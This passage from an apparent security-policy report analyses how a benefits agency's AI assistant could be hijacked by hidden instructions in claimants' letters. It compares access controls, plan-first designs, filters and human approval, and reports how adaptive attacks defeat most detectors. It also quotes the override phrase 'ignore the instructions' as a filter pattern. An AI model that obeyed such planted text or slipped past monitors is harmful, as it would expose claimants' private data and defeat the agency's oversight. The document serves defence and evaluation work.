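| Input validation (SI-10) | The system checks that inputs are valid. | Software looks for invisible text and likely instructions, and sends suspect letters to a person. | Detection and false-alarm rates on a set of altered and ordinary letters |
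| Output filtering (SI-15) | The system checks that output is consistent with what it should contain. | Software compares personal details in each draft with the letter-writer's file. | Drafts containing another claimant's address, all stopped |
| System monitoring (SI-04) | The agency watches for attacks and unauthorised use. | An alert goes out when the model requests another person's file, even if the request fails. | Alert records from a staged attack, and the time staff took to respond |
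| Change control (CM-03) | The agency reviews and approves changes to the system. | The model version, standing instructions and tool descriptions all count as configuration, and any change triggers new tests. | A record that matches each version to its test results |
| Supplier assessment (SR-06) | The agency regularly reviews the risks from its suppliers. | The cloud company must share injection test results and give notice before it replaces the model. | The contract, the company's notices and the agency's own retests |

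If the man's letter arrives after the agency has made these changes, input validation may catch the white text. If it doesn't, and the model requests his former wife's file, access enforcement refuses the request and monitoring reports it. The access rule works even if the model follows the white text, because the model has no part in applying the rule. The drawback is that when an honest claimant writes about a spouse's case, the caseworker will have to open the spouse's file herself.

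An assessor can check access enforcement much as they would in any other software. If the code compares two claimant numbers and refuses the request when they differ, a code review and a modest number of tests will provide good evidence that the control works.

Input validation is harder to assess because, as with the model itself, a test yields only an error rate. Suppose the detector misses 60 of 600 altered test letters. It still checks inputs, so the agency could argue that it meets the ordinary requirement despite missing 10% of them. The catalogue sets no maximum error rate, so the official who authorises the system has to decide whether 10% is acceptable. That decision should depend on what the other controls would stop.

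They would not stop every attack. When hidden text in a claimant's own medical report falsifies the summary, the assistant opens only his file, sends nothing outside the agency and includes nobody else's details, so it stays within the rules for access, information flow and output. If the detector misses the hidden text, the agency depends on a caseworker reading the report as well as the summary. The agency could require this whenever a summary affects a payment, but the assistant would then save less time.

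NIST's predictive AI outline includes six of the agency's eight controls, either as worked examples or as candidates. It omits information flow enforcement and supplier assessment, though NIST says its list is incomplete. A program that scores job applicants has fewer ways to send information to the wrong place than an assistant that searches files and writes letters. The predictive overlay is therefore a poor substitute for the missing generative one.

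### Whether existing controls are enough

NIST holds that AI mostly needs familiar controls, tailored to it. Pillitteri and Vassilev expect the controls for AI to "largely be similar to those required for any type of software". An AI system runs on ordinary servers, accounts, networks and databases, and many attacks on it pass through them. NIST gives the example of encrypting a model's stored parameters, which is no different from encrypting any other stored data.

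Using the existing catalogue is also practical, because agencies already know it and have staff and procedures for assessing its controls. A separate set of AI controls would give them two overlapping lists for one system. Participants in NIST's consultations felt strongly that the institute should build on existing practice. The benefits example supports them up to a point, since access enforcement, a control much older than language models, prevents the leak of the woman's address.

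The case for new controls starts with how AI differs from other software. The August 2025 concept paper, as quoted by MeriTalk, says that AI systems "introduce different security challenges and risks than traditional software". Megas and colleagues write that some vulnerabilities are inherent to the model or its training data, which makes them hard to fix. An agency can usually patch a flaw in a database program, but no patch reliably stops a language model from following instructions in a letter.

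Some commenters on the Profile made a similar argument about the phrase "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which the draft uses wherever NIST found nothing specific to AI. They said prompt attacks, theft of a model's parameters and risks from training data go beyond what standard controls cover. One suggestion was to agree on minimum standards for AI systems in areas such as activity records, agents' privileges and the tests a system must pass during recovery from an incident.

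NIST proposed to replace the phrase with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", but its preferred definition of that wording still describes the existing security programme as sufficient for AI. NIST did not choose an alternative with an instruction for organisations to make sure their safeguards covered AI components, integrations, and "output and action channels". That reminder would have been useful to the benefits agency, whose ordinary controls protected the database but let the assistant's account open every file.

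NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020) addresses both functionality, meaning the strength of the safeguards, and assurance, meaning how much confidence an organisation can have in them. This distinction helps to show where the two sides disagree. The advocates of tailoring have the better case on functionality, because every safeguard in the benefits example fits under an existing control.

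Their case is weaker on assurance, as the detector with a 10% failure rate shows. An agency could still set a maximum attack success rate under an enhancement on quality metrics (SA-15(01)), which lets an organisation set standards for a system's development. The January outline adds that models should meet these standards before deployment. But the enhancement is outside the moderate baseline, and each agency would choose its own limit and test. A shared test with an agreed pass mark would do more to close this gap than another general control on AI.

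AI agents may yet provide a stronger argument for new controls, because a series of individually permitted actions can cause harm. In January 2026 NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public about possible gaps in existing cybersecurity approaches for agents, with answers due by 9 March. NIST also asked workshop participants whether the overlays, the catalogue itself or separate guidance should address any risks that SP 800-53 does not cover well. NIST could tailor an overlay to one kind of AI, but agencies could ignore it. A new control in the catalogue would have more authority, but it would have to make sense for every kind of system, and agencies would have to adopt it only if NIST also added it to a baseline.

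## Limiting what AI agents can reach and do

In the worked example, one rule blocks access to the former wife's file even if the model follows the man's hidden text. This is the main argument for putting access limits first. Training and filters lower the chance that an attack fools the model, but an attacker can keep trying. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figures for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding tasks: 4.7% succeeded with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred.

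Limiting an AI assistant's access reduces the damage an attack can do. For example, a benefits office might hold 50,000 files and use an assistant to process letters. If the assistant's account can open every file, one successful attack through a letter can expose any of them. If the account can open only the letter-writer's file, the attacker learns little that he didn't already know. The limit also reduces the harm from mistakes, such as a model confusing two claimants with the same name. However, an assistant with less access can do less work, and an attacker can still misuse whatever access remains.

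### The joint guidance of May 2026

On 1 May 2026 six cybersecurity agencies published joint guidance on agents, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). The Directorate wrote it with CISA and the National Security Agency in the United States and the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They group the risks into five categories and illustrate each with a scenario:

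- **Privilege.** A procurement agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent did it.
- **Design and configuration.** A customer support agent checks its permissions once, at start-up. It keeps relying on the old answer after an attacker has compromised one of its components.
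- **Behaviour.** An insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.
- **Structure.** Agents that depend on one another pass on errors, so that one agent's invention becomes another's fact.
- **Accountability.** Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and nobody can tell from the logs which of them caused it.

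In the procurement, support and patching scenarios, much of the harm comes from access that the agent didn't need. When announcing the guidance, CISA (2026) summarized it in four recommendations, one of which is to deny agents broad or unrestricted access.

The six agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Read literally, this rules out the benefits assistant, because medical reports and bank details are sensitive even if drafting letters is low-risk. The guidance is advisory, so the benefits agency could still use the assistant, but the official who authorises it should record why.

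Staged deployment is a compromise. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend starting with little access and autonomy, expanding both as evaluations support it, and cutting them back after failures. The benefits agency could begin with an assistant that sorts letters by subject and has no connection to the database. It could later let the assistant summarise letters, and open files only after that stage. The agency should decide in advance which failures would return the assistant to an earlier stage.

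The agencies want organisations to classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to keep earlier versions of the system so that staff can return to one that worked. Agents should have no write access to logs. A person should approve any action that has a high impact or is hard to reverse before the agent takes it. In the benefits office, staff can easily delete a draft letter but cannot recall a posted one, so approval should come after drafting and before posting.

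### Identities, credentials and permissions

**Each agent has its own identity.** The benefits agency creates a pair of cryptographic keys for the assistant. It stores the private key securely and enters the public key in a registry, along with the roles the assistant may perform. When the assistant's software connects to the database, it proves that it holds the private key, and the database proves its own identity too. The database rejects any agent not in the registry. Staff can then use the logs to distinguish the assistant's actions from a caseworker's, and can shut the assistant out by removing its registry entry. If several agents share one key, anyone who steals it can impersonate all of them.

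**Short-lived credentials.** If a password never expires, a thief can use it for years. The guidance recommends credentials that expire when the job is complete. For each letter, the assistant's software would request a credential from an issuing service, which checks the registry and grants access to certain operations for perhaps five minutes. The database checks the credential at every request, which avoids the failure in the customer support scenario. For high-impact actions, the service issues a credential only when it is needed.

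An agent with more access than its user can become a "confused deputy" that does things for the user that they could not do themselves. The guidance gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings. Passing the user's identity along with each request limits the agent to what both it and the user are allowed to do.

In the benefits office this achieves little, because every caseworker can open every file. The agency needs a narrower limit, so it can write the letter's case number into the short-lived credential, and the database then refuses requests for any other case. The number has to come from the claimant's website login or from a mailroom clerk, because if the model takes it from the letter, whoever wrote the letter can choose which case the agent opens.

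**Lists of allowed tools.** Code between the model and its tools checks each request against a list of approved tools and blocks requests for any other tool. The agencies recommend listing approved versions as well as names. This could stop the WhatsApp attack described earlier, in which researchers changed a tool's description after installation, but only if a changed description counts as a new version.

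Restricting an agent to a list of approved tools is a coarse limit. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an agent is allowed to send email, an injected instruction can still leak data in a plausible message. Progent, an open-source system, applies more precise rules that also check what the agent passes to a tool, such as the recipient's address. In its developers' tests on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, it reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%.

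Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on part of AgentDojo. Progent cut the attacks' average success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack they wrote to deceive Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. But the share of tasks the agent completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. Many of those calls went to a model that writes and updates Progent's rules as the agent works. The benefits assistant does the same job all day, so the agency's developers could write its rules once, by hand.

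### Separating planning from reading

Permissions limit which actions an agent can take. Other designs prevent the text an agent reads from determining which of those actions it takes. Narisetty and colleagues compare these designs to the separate channels that protect databases, which solved a problem that better detection of malicious input had not.

CaMeL, a design from 2025, uses two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how it works:

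1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of the documents.
2. It writes a short program that specifies which tools to call, in what order and under what conditions.
3. The program runs. Whenever it needs something from a document, it hands the text to a quarantined model, which can read and write but cannot call tools.
4. The software that runs the program keeps track of where each value came from. Before each tool call it can check rules, for example that private data may go only to people authorised to read it.

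For the benefits assistant, the program would fetch the letter, open the file for the logged case number, have the quarantined model write a summary and a reply, and save both. The quarantined model may well follow the white text, but it can only write words, and no step in the program opens a second file. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalizes this idea by comparing an agent with an imaginary one that runs the same plan and never obeys untrusted text. When the plan is fixed, an injection can make the real agent's answers wrong but cannot add an action.

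The attacker can still influence the values the plan uses. If the program uses the quarantined model to find the case number in the letter, the man can supply his former wife's number and the program will open her file. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), which extends the design to agents that operate a computer screen, notes that a fixed plan does not by itself protect the data flowing through it. Protecting the data requires the additional rules in step 4, which depend on correct labels. A caseworker who pastes a paragraph of the letter into her request labels the man's text as trusted.

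Microsoft's FIDES, introduced in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), is more flexible. It labels all data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both counts as untrusted. The planning model normally passes untrusted text along without reading it. It may read the text, but its later decisions then count as untrusted, and it needs a person's approval for most consequential actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor, Prudentia, which gives the planning model the rules beforehand so that it can plan actions that comply with them.

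### What these designs cost

With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No attack of the kind CaMeL covers succeeded, but it used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

However, AgentDojo suits CaMeL, which plans in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan because of something it finds along the way. All 60 of *AgentDyn*'s own tasks require this. The documents in these tasks also contain legitimate instructions, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. The table shows results for two of the models tested, with task completion measured when there was no attack. DRIFT also plans in advance, but it can approve some departures from the plan.

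| Defence | Attacks that succeeded, GPT-4o | Attacks that succeeded, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 20.6% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 1.7% | 1.6% | 6.7% | 25.0% |
| DRIFT | 0.8% | 1.1% | 30.0% | 36.7% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed no tasks. The benefits assistant's work is more like the tasks in AgentDojo, since nearly every letter needs the same few steps. But a letter about an old appeal might need a document that the standard plan doesn't fetch. The agency could add branches to the plan for common exceptions and leave the rest to caseworkers.

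Both sets of results come mainly from older models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with teams of agents on five models, of which GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 were the strongest. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models, but by only 13.4 points for the strongest two, which implies a loss of about 27 points for the other three. This difference suggests that better models write better plans.

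Newer models also resist the standard attacks without added defenses. Of 949 attacks on undefended agents, none succeeded against GPT-5.5, compared with 1.5% against Fable 5 and 36.1% against the older GPT-4.1. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the benchmark's attacks are fixed, so the results do not show general robustness. Newer models have therefore reduced CaMeL's overhead but made its benefit harder to demonstrate on ordinary benchmarks.

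The loss of completed work may be larger than these figures suggest, because Peters-Gill and colleagues switched off the rules on data in step 4. Garby and Gordon (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that those rules halve the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that CaMeL completes. Their own design has mathematically proven security properties and always enforces its rules. It did about as well as CaMeL did with the data rules off, and attacks on it succeeded in two of 1,296 runs.

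CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested three agents that all used CaMeL. The first fetched data on job applicants from a database containing an injected instruction. A coordinating agent summarised the data and included the summary in its request to the third agent, which sent messages. The third agent's planning model treated the injected instruction as part of the request and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. When the researchers made the agents send instructions and data through separate channels, no attack in the benchmark succeeded. An agency that splits its assistant into a reading agent and a database agent would need the same separation.

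Determined attackers have hardly tested any of these designs. Narisetty and colleagues point out that most of the published results come from fixed sets of attacks, and that an earlier generation of defences looked just as strong until researchers wrote attacks specifically for them. Software that compares labels should be harder to fool than a model that judges text. The team's test of Progent supports this, but it used one weak model and one style of attack.

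### What remains of the attack on the benefits assistant

| Limit | Effect on the request for the former wife's file | Other effects |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | None: the assistant makes the request under its own valid identity. | Logs show that the assistant opened the file. |
| Short-lived credential | None: the attack happens while the credential is valid. | A stolen credential soon becomes useless. |
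| Caseworker's permissions | None: caseworkers can open every file. | The assistant stays out of systems closed to caseworkers, such as payroll. |
| Credential for one case | The database refuses the request. | A letter about two people's cases needs more work from the caseworker. |
| List of allowed tools | None: searching and drafting are both on the list. | The assistant cannot send email itself. |
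| Plan fixed before reading | The plan has no step that opens a second file. | Unusual letters may not fit the plan. |
| Caseworker's approval | None: she sees only the finished draft. | She may notice the address before she sends the reply. |

The letter still reaches the model, which may still follow the instructions in it. Only two of the seven limits stop the attack when the assistant tries to open the file. An agency could therefore adopt most of the guidance on identity and credentials and its assistant could still send the man the address.

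Even the two effective limits work only if her address is stored nowhere but in her own file. If the couple once claimed as a household, his file may link to her current record, and the assistant is allowed to open his file. The agency would have to find and remove such links, or hide the linked details from the assistant.

As with the eight controls chosen earlier, the assistant could still give a false summary of the man's own case. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude this kind of harm from its scope. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) also warns that a response drafted by a quarantined model may carry further injected instructions to the user's colleagues. If the office files its replies and the assistant later reads them, the man's instructions could reach the assistant again after it has finished with his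 letter.

### Human approval as a control

The usual last defence against harmful actions that the other limits allow is to require a person's approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which software first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and refers the rest to a person. According to the joint guidance, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

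Some of the studies above rely on human approval being effective. Kolluri and colleagues report that no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but they assume that a person would have stopped any harmful action that came up for approval.

The largest experiment suggests that human approval often fails to stop dangerous commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers who used the company's coding agent in a practice environment. Once per session, the researchers replaced an ordinary approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

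Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since it was about to replace most approval requests with that classifier. The testers also had no real project at risk. Still, the company reports that its actual users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that people pay more attention to a whole plan than to single steps, though they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to security.

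*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do to the files (some reports fell into both groups). Because the study covered only reports of damage, it doesn't show how often review works. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

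Even an attentive reviewer may not be able to tell whether an action is safe. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) observes that the action itself may not contain the information needed to judge it. The commands in Anthropic's study were plainly dangerous, but a reviewer can't tell from a benefits letter alone whether it has the right address.

One option is for agents to ask people for approval less often. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft favours referring only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. Stricter limits on agents make this easier, because actions the software blocks need no approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent's tools in this way as safe, but says it takes a lot of work because each new capability must be configured separately.

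Labelling data also reduces the number of approval requests. Kolluri and colleagues found that Prudentia, using OpenAI's o3-mini, completed 59.1% of AgentDojo's tasks without any approvals, compared with 24.3% for an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action. Prudentia can also ask a person to vouch for a document once, so that an email listing ten chores needs one approval instead of ten. But that approval also covers any hidden instruction in the email. A caseworker who vouched for the man's letter would also be vouching for the white text, which she couldn't see unless her screen showed the plain text that the model receives.

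A second response is to include more information in each request. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests showing whether the user could undo the action, and Kolluri and colleagues suggest showing where the data came from. The benefits agency could print a case number beside every address in a draft, in red if it differs from the letter-writer's case number. The caseworker could then see the mistake without opening the file.

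Managers can also test the reviewers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether people catch them, moving staff between tasks, and choosing reviewers who gain nothing from approving. In the benefits office, a supervisor could add a few drafts with made-up addresses to the queue each month and intercept any that caseworkers approved. If caseworkers caught 30 of 40, the agency would have a measured failure rate of 25% for a control that most organisations assume will work. It could then check whether the rate rose on busy days.

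## Filtering, testing and the limits of guardrails

Guardrails reduce the number of bad drafts that reach a caseworker, so she can check the rest more carefully. They work by keeping malicious text away from the model, training the model to resist it, or catching harmful output before anyone acts on it. An agency can add most of them without redesigning its system, and they stop many crude attacks. However, attackers who study a particular guardrail usually get past it, so an agency needs to know how each kind fails and how often.

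### What each guardrail checks

The simplest input filter is a list of patterns. Before a letter reaches the model, ordinary code compares it with phrases that often appear in attacks, such as "ignore the instructions", and holds any letter that matches. The filter misses any attack whose wording is not on the list. It also holds harmless letters, such as one from a claimant who complains that a clerk told her to ignore the instructions on a form.

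An injection detector is a second, usually much smaller, model trained on ordinary text and known attacks. It gives each new text a score. The agency sets a threshold, and letters that score above it go to a person. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also holds up more legitimate letters. Detectors have particular trouble with attacks that look like routine business. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that many successful injections were not obviously harmful, especially out of context.

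Some detectors examine a text's effect on an agent instead of the text's wording. One of them, MELON, runs the agent twice on the same document and replaces the user's request with a harmless one in the second run. If the agent calls the same tool both times, the document probably caused the call, and MELON raises an alarm. The method is weaker against an attacker who knows about the second run.

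Other guardrails rely on the model itself. Developers can use special markers to separate documents from instructions ("spotlighting") or repeat the user's request after the document ("sandwiching"). They can also train the model to refuse attacks by showing it examples paired with suitable responses. A model trained this way can base its refusal on the whole input, but a failure to refuse does not trigger an alert.

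An output filter checks the model's draft or requested action. It works best when the agency can specify exactly what must not appear. The benefits office's filter, which checks addresses in a draft against the letter-writer's file, would miss "the blue house opposite the station" and would block a legitimate reply that had to mention a relative's address.

### Two calculations

Suppose a filter misses 1% of attacks and each attempt is independent. The chance that it stops 500 attempts in a row is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%. To reduce that chance to 1%, the filter could miss only about one attack in 50,000.

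Real attempts are rarely independent. If a filter always gives the same answer to the same letter, sending that letter 500 times achieves no more than sending it once. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* shows a milder version of this effect. The rise from 57% to 80% mentioned earlier came from making 25 attempts at each of five tasks. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. Some tasks were much harder than others, so the averages hide how little repetition helps with the hardest. But an attacker who learns from each failure can do better than the formula predicts. He may also be able to buy the same commercial filter and test letters on his own computer instead of sending 500 to the agency.

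The second calculation concerns false alarms. Suppose an agency scans 100,000 documents a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its detector catches 99% of malicious documents (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones.

| | Malicious | Ordinary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |
| Alarms | 9.9 | 999.9 | 1,009.8 |

Only 9.9 of the 1,009.8 alarms, or about 1%, are real. If each alarm takes three minutes to review, staff will spend about 50 hours a day reviewing them, and they may start dismissing alarms as carelessly as the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved commands. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

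How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. If a security analyst must investigate each one, a 1% false-alarm rate probably creates too much work. If a caseworker instead handles each flagged letter without the assistant, the agency loses only the time the assistant would have saved on 1% of its letters. The agency can then choose a lower threshold and catch more attacks.

### Attackers who adapt to a defence

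Developers often test a guardrail against a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, instead let attackers revise their attempts in response to each defence. They tested 12 published defences, and the original papers for most of them had reported attack success rates near zero. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The table shows their results for an agent based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last four defences before MELON are detectors.

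| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% |
| Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% |

PIGuard resisted attacks best, but it almost halved the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed. Training a model to resist injections worked no better than using detectors. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive attacks 96%. The automated attack succeeded in 69% of 29 scenarios, while human contestants in a public competition, attempting the same scenarios, collectively succeeded in all of them.

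These attackers had advantages that a letter-writer would lack. The automated attack could query the system up to 800 times per scenario and received the detectors' confidence scores. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a determined attacker could break each defence, not what resources that would take. They still regard detectors as useful against unsophisticated attacks. They left out CaMeL and similar designs, which fix the system's plan in advance, because attacks on that plan would have been certain to fail in most of their scenarios.

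Other studies also found that adaptive attacks weaken defences, though the size of the effect varies. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks beat all eight defences tested, with success rates above 50%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports a smaller change on a small model, Qwen3-4B, where the highest success rate, averaged across defences, rose from 21.7% to 41.8%.

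*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested web-browsing agents against misleading pop-ups. Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average across 21 combinations of agent and defence. That average is weak evidence of how much adaptation helped attackers, because most of the defences had already failed against fixed pop-ups. The effect is clearest for the few defences that had worked. The success rate of attacks on SnapGuard, which analyses screenshots, rose from 15.9% to 80.6% on one type of agent and from 24.3% to 78.3% on the other. All the agents used the same small model, and a stronger one might have resisted better.

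Zhang and colleagues then retrained one detector on their own attack pages. It stopped all the fixed attacks, but its false-alarm rate on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% on one type of agent and 76.7% on the other. Many users would probably switch such a detector off.

A long test can also reveal weaknesses that a short one misses. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) set an automated attacker against a chatbot whose standing instructions contained three secrets. They compared nine configurations, including one with no defence. After 250 attacks, only the undefended chatbot had revealed all three secrets. In longer tests, the input filter failed after about 390 attacks, and each defence that relied on the model to protect itself failed within 2,800.

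Deep and colleagues recorded no leaks in 15,000 attacks when an output filter blocked any text copied from the instructions, whether the filter was used alone or with the other defences. That count may understate the leaks because they were detected by exact matching, much as the filter worked, so a paraphrased or encoded secret could have passed through uncounted. Swept AI, the company behind most of the work, also sells tests of this kind. Still, the experiment supports using exact checks where an agency knows which values it must protect.

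Attack success rates alone can make a poor defence look good. *MINE* (2026) tested systems that answer questions about a document and found that two defences, one of them MELON, kept attacks down only by discarding the document. On one dataset, fewer than 10% of their answers were correct. According to *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), spotlighting barely affected attacks that tamper with the agent's own task, such as a letter written to falsify a medical summary. The success rate of these attacks fell from 23.2% to 22.1% on DeepSeek V3.1 and from 11.1% to 8.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

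Some training methods seem to withstand attackers that adapt. *CoER* (2026) describes a model trained against an attacker that kept improving. When the researchers stopped training the model and let the attacker continue, no version of the attacker succeeded in more than 7 of 1,187 cases (0.6%). These versions all descended from the attacker used in training, so an unrelated attacker might do better.

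Better safeguards can also make attacks slower. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, one of which took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other for certain kinds of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours, though AISI's testers broke every system they tried. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Such delays may deter a casual attacker, but an organised group could spend seven hours on an attack and then use it against many agencies.

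### The mathematical result from NIST

On 9 June 2026 NIST announced a proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts". Apostol Vassilev, the NIST scientist who also led the work on the attack taxonomy, wrote the proof. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

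Vassilev represents guardrails as a checker that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the checker can verify the proof. A policy marks certain prompts as unacceptable. Vassilev's main theorem is that for any such checker, there is a true statement about these prompts that the checker will not accept, whatever proof it receives.

The theorem assumes an ideal system with unlimited computing power and no limit on the length of prompts. The number of unacceptable prompts is then infinite, because anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless words. The proof goes as follows:

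1. Choose a large number *n*. For an unacceptable prompt *x*, let *T* be the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits".
2. Only finitely many programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. *T* is therefore true of infinitely many unacceptable prompts.
3. Suppose the checker could verify *T* for at least one of them. A program could then search through all the prompts and proofs, and output the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
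4. This program has to contain the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits, and some code of fixed length. If *n* is large enough, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
5. A program shorter than *n* bits would then output *x*, although the checker has just verified that none exists. This contradiction means that the checker can never verify *T* for any of the prompts.

A second theorem covers real systems, which limit the length of their input. It assumes that such a system has access to every program that outputs text up to that length. In one of the proof's two cases, *T* is false for every unacceptable prompt, so the checker makes no mistake by failing to verify it.

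The unprovable statement is about the length of programs that produce a prompt, not whether the prompt gets past a filter. A filter can block a prompt without proving anything about it, and a filter that blocked everything would stop every attack, though it would make the system unusable. NIST's broader claim that some prompt will always defeat the guardrails therefore needs a further argument. Vassilev argues informally that human language is so ambiguous that people can hide harmful intent in effectively limitless ways, while a policy has a finite number of rules. The experiments with adaptive attackers support NIST's claim more directly than the theorem does.

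The theorem also does not show that filters are useless. It gives no failure rate, so an agency can't use it to determine whether a filter misses one attack in ten or one in a million. Vassilev notes that the proof does not give attackers a method for getting past filters, and that updating the rules makes their task harder. The theorem gives no reason to expect the benefits office's access rule to fail, since that rule does not depend on how a letter is worded.

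NIST recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates to guardrails, and preparations to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack require more resources than attackers have. This advice makes sense even if one doubts the broad reading of the theorem, because the experiments show that defences fail and that better ones take longer to break.

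### Testing before deployment

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission. The benefits agency should have its red team attack the complete assistant, including the filters, search tool and drafting tool, because testing the model alone would not show whether the database blocks a request for the wrong file. The team should try every route by which outside text can reach the assistant, including uploaded letters, scanned paper and documents already in the case files. It should also agree with the agency on which harms it will try to cause, such as revealing another claimant's address or falsifying a summary.

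Testers should know how the defences work, as Nasr and colleagues recommend, because an agency can't rely on attackers' ignorance. When CAISI and its British partners wrote attacks specifically for one version of Claude, the success rate rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81%. They measured the results on tasks they hadn't used to develop the attacks, and the same attacks also worked in three other simulated workplaces.

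An agency should set its pass marks before it sees the results, with a separate one for each harm. CAISI's average of 57% combined tasks as different as sending a harmless email and stealing a user's largest files. The benefits agency might use criteria like these, which are invented for illustration:

| Result in testing | Pass mark | If the assistant fails |
|---|---|---|
| It opens another claimant's file | Never, with a code review as further evidence | No access to case files until developers fix the fault |
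| Hidden text falsifies a summary | At most 2% of attacked letters | Caseworkers read every original letter |
| The detector holds an honest letter | At most 1% of ordinary letters | Developers adjust or replace the detector |
| It handles an ordinary letter correctly | At least 95% of ordinary letters | Only simple letters go to the assistant |

The last two rows stop developers from passing the security test with an assistant that blocks or mishandles too many honest letters. The official who authorises the system should approve all four pass marks.

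Testing can't establish the very low error rates that filters would need against persistent attackers. To show with 95% confidence that a filter misses fewer than one attack in 50,000, an agency would need to run about 150,000 test attacks with no misses. This is another reason to enforce the most important limits in ordinary code. For defences that do depend on a model, Deep and colleagues warn that testing for fewer than 50 to 100 rounds (500 to 1,000 attacks in their set-up) may make a defence look much stronger than it is.

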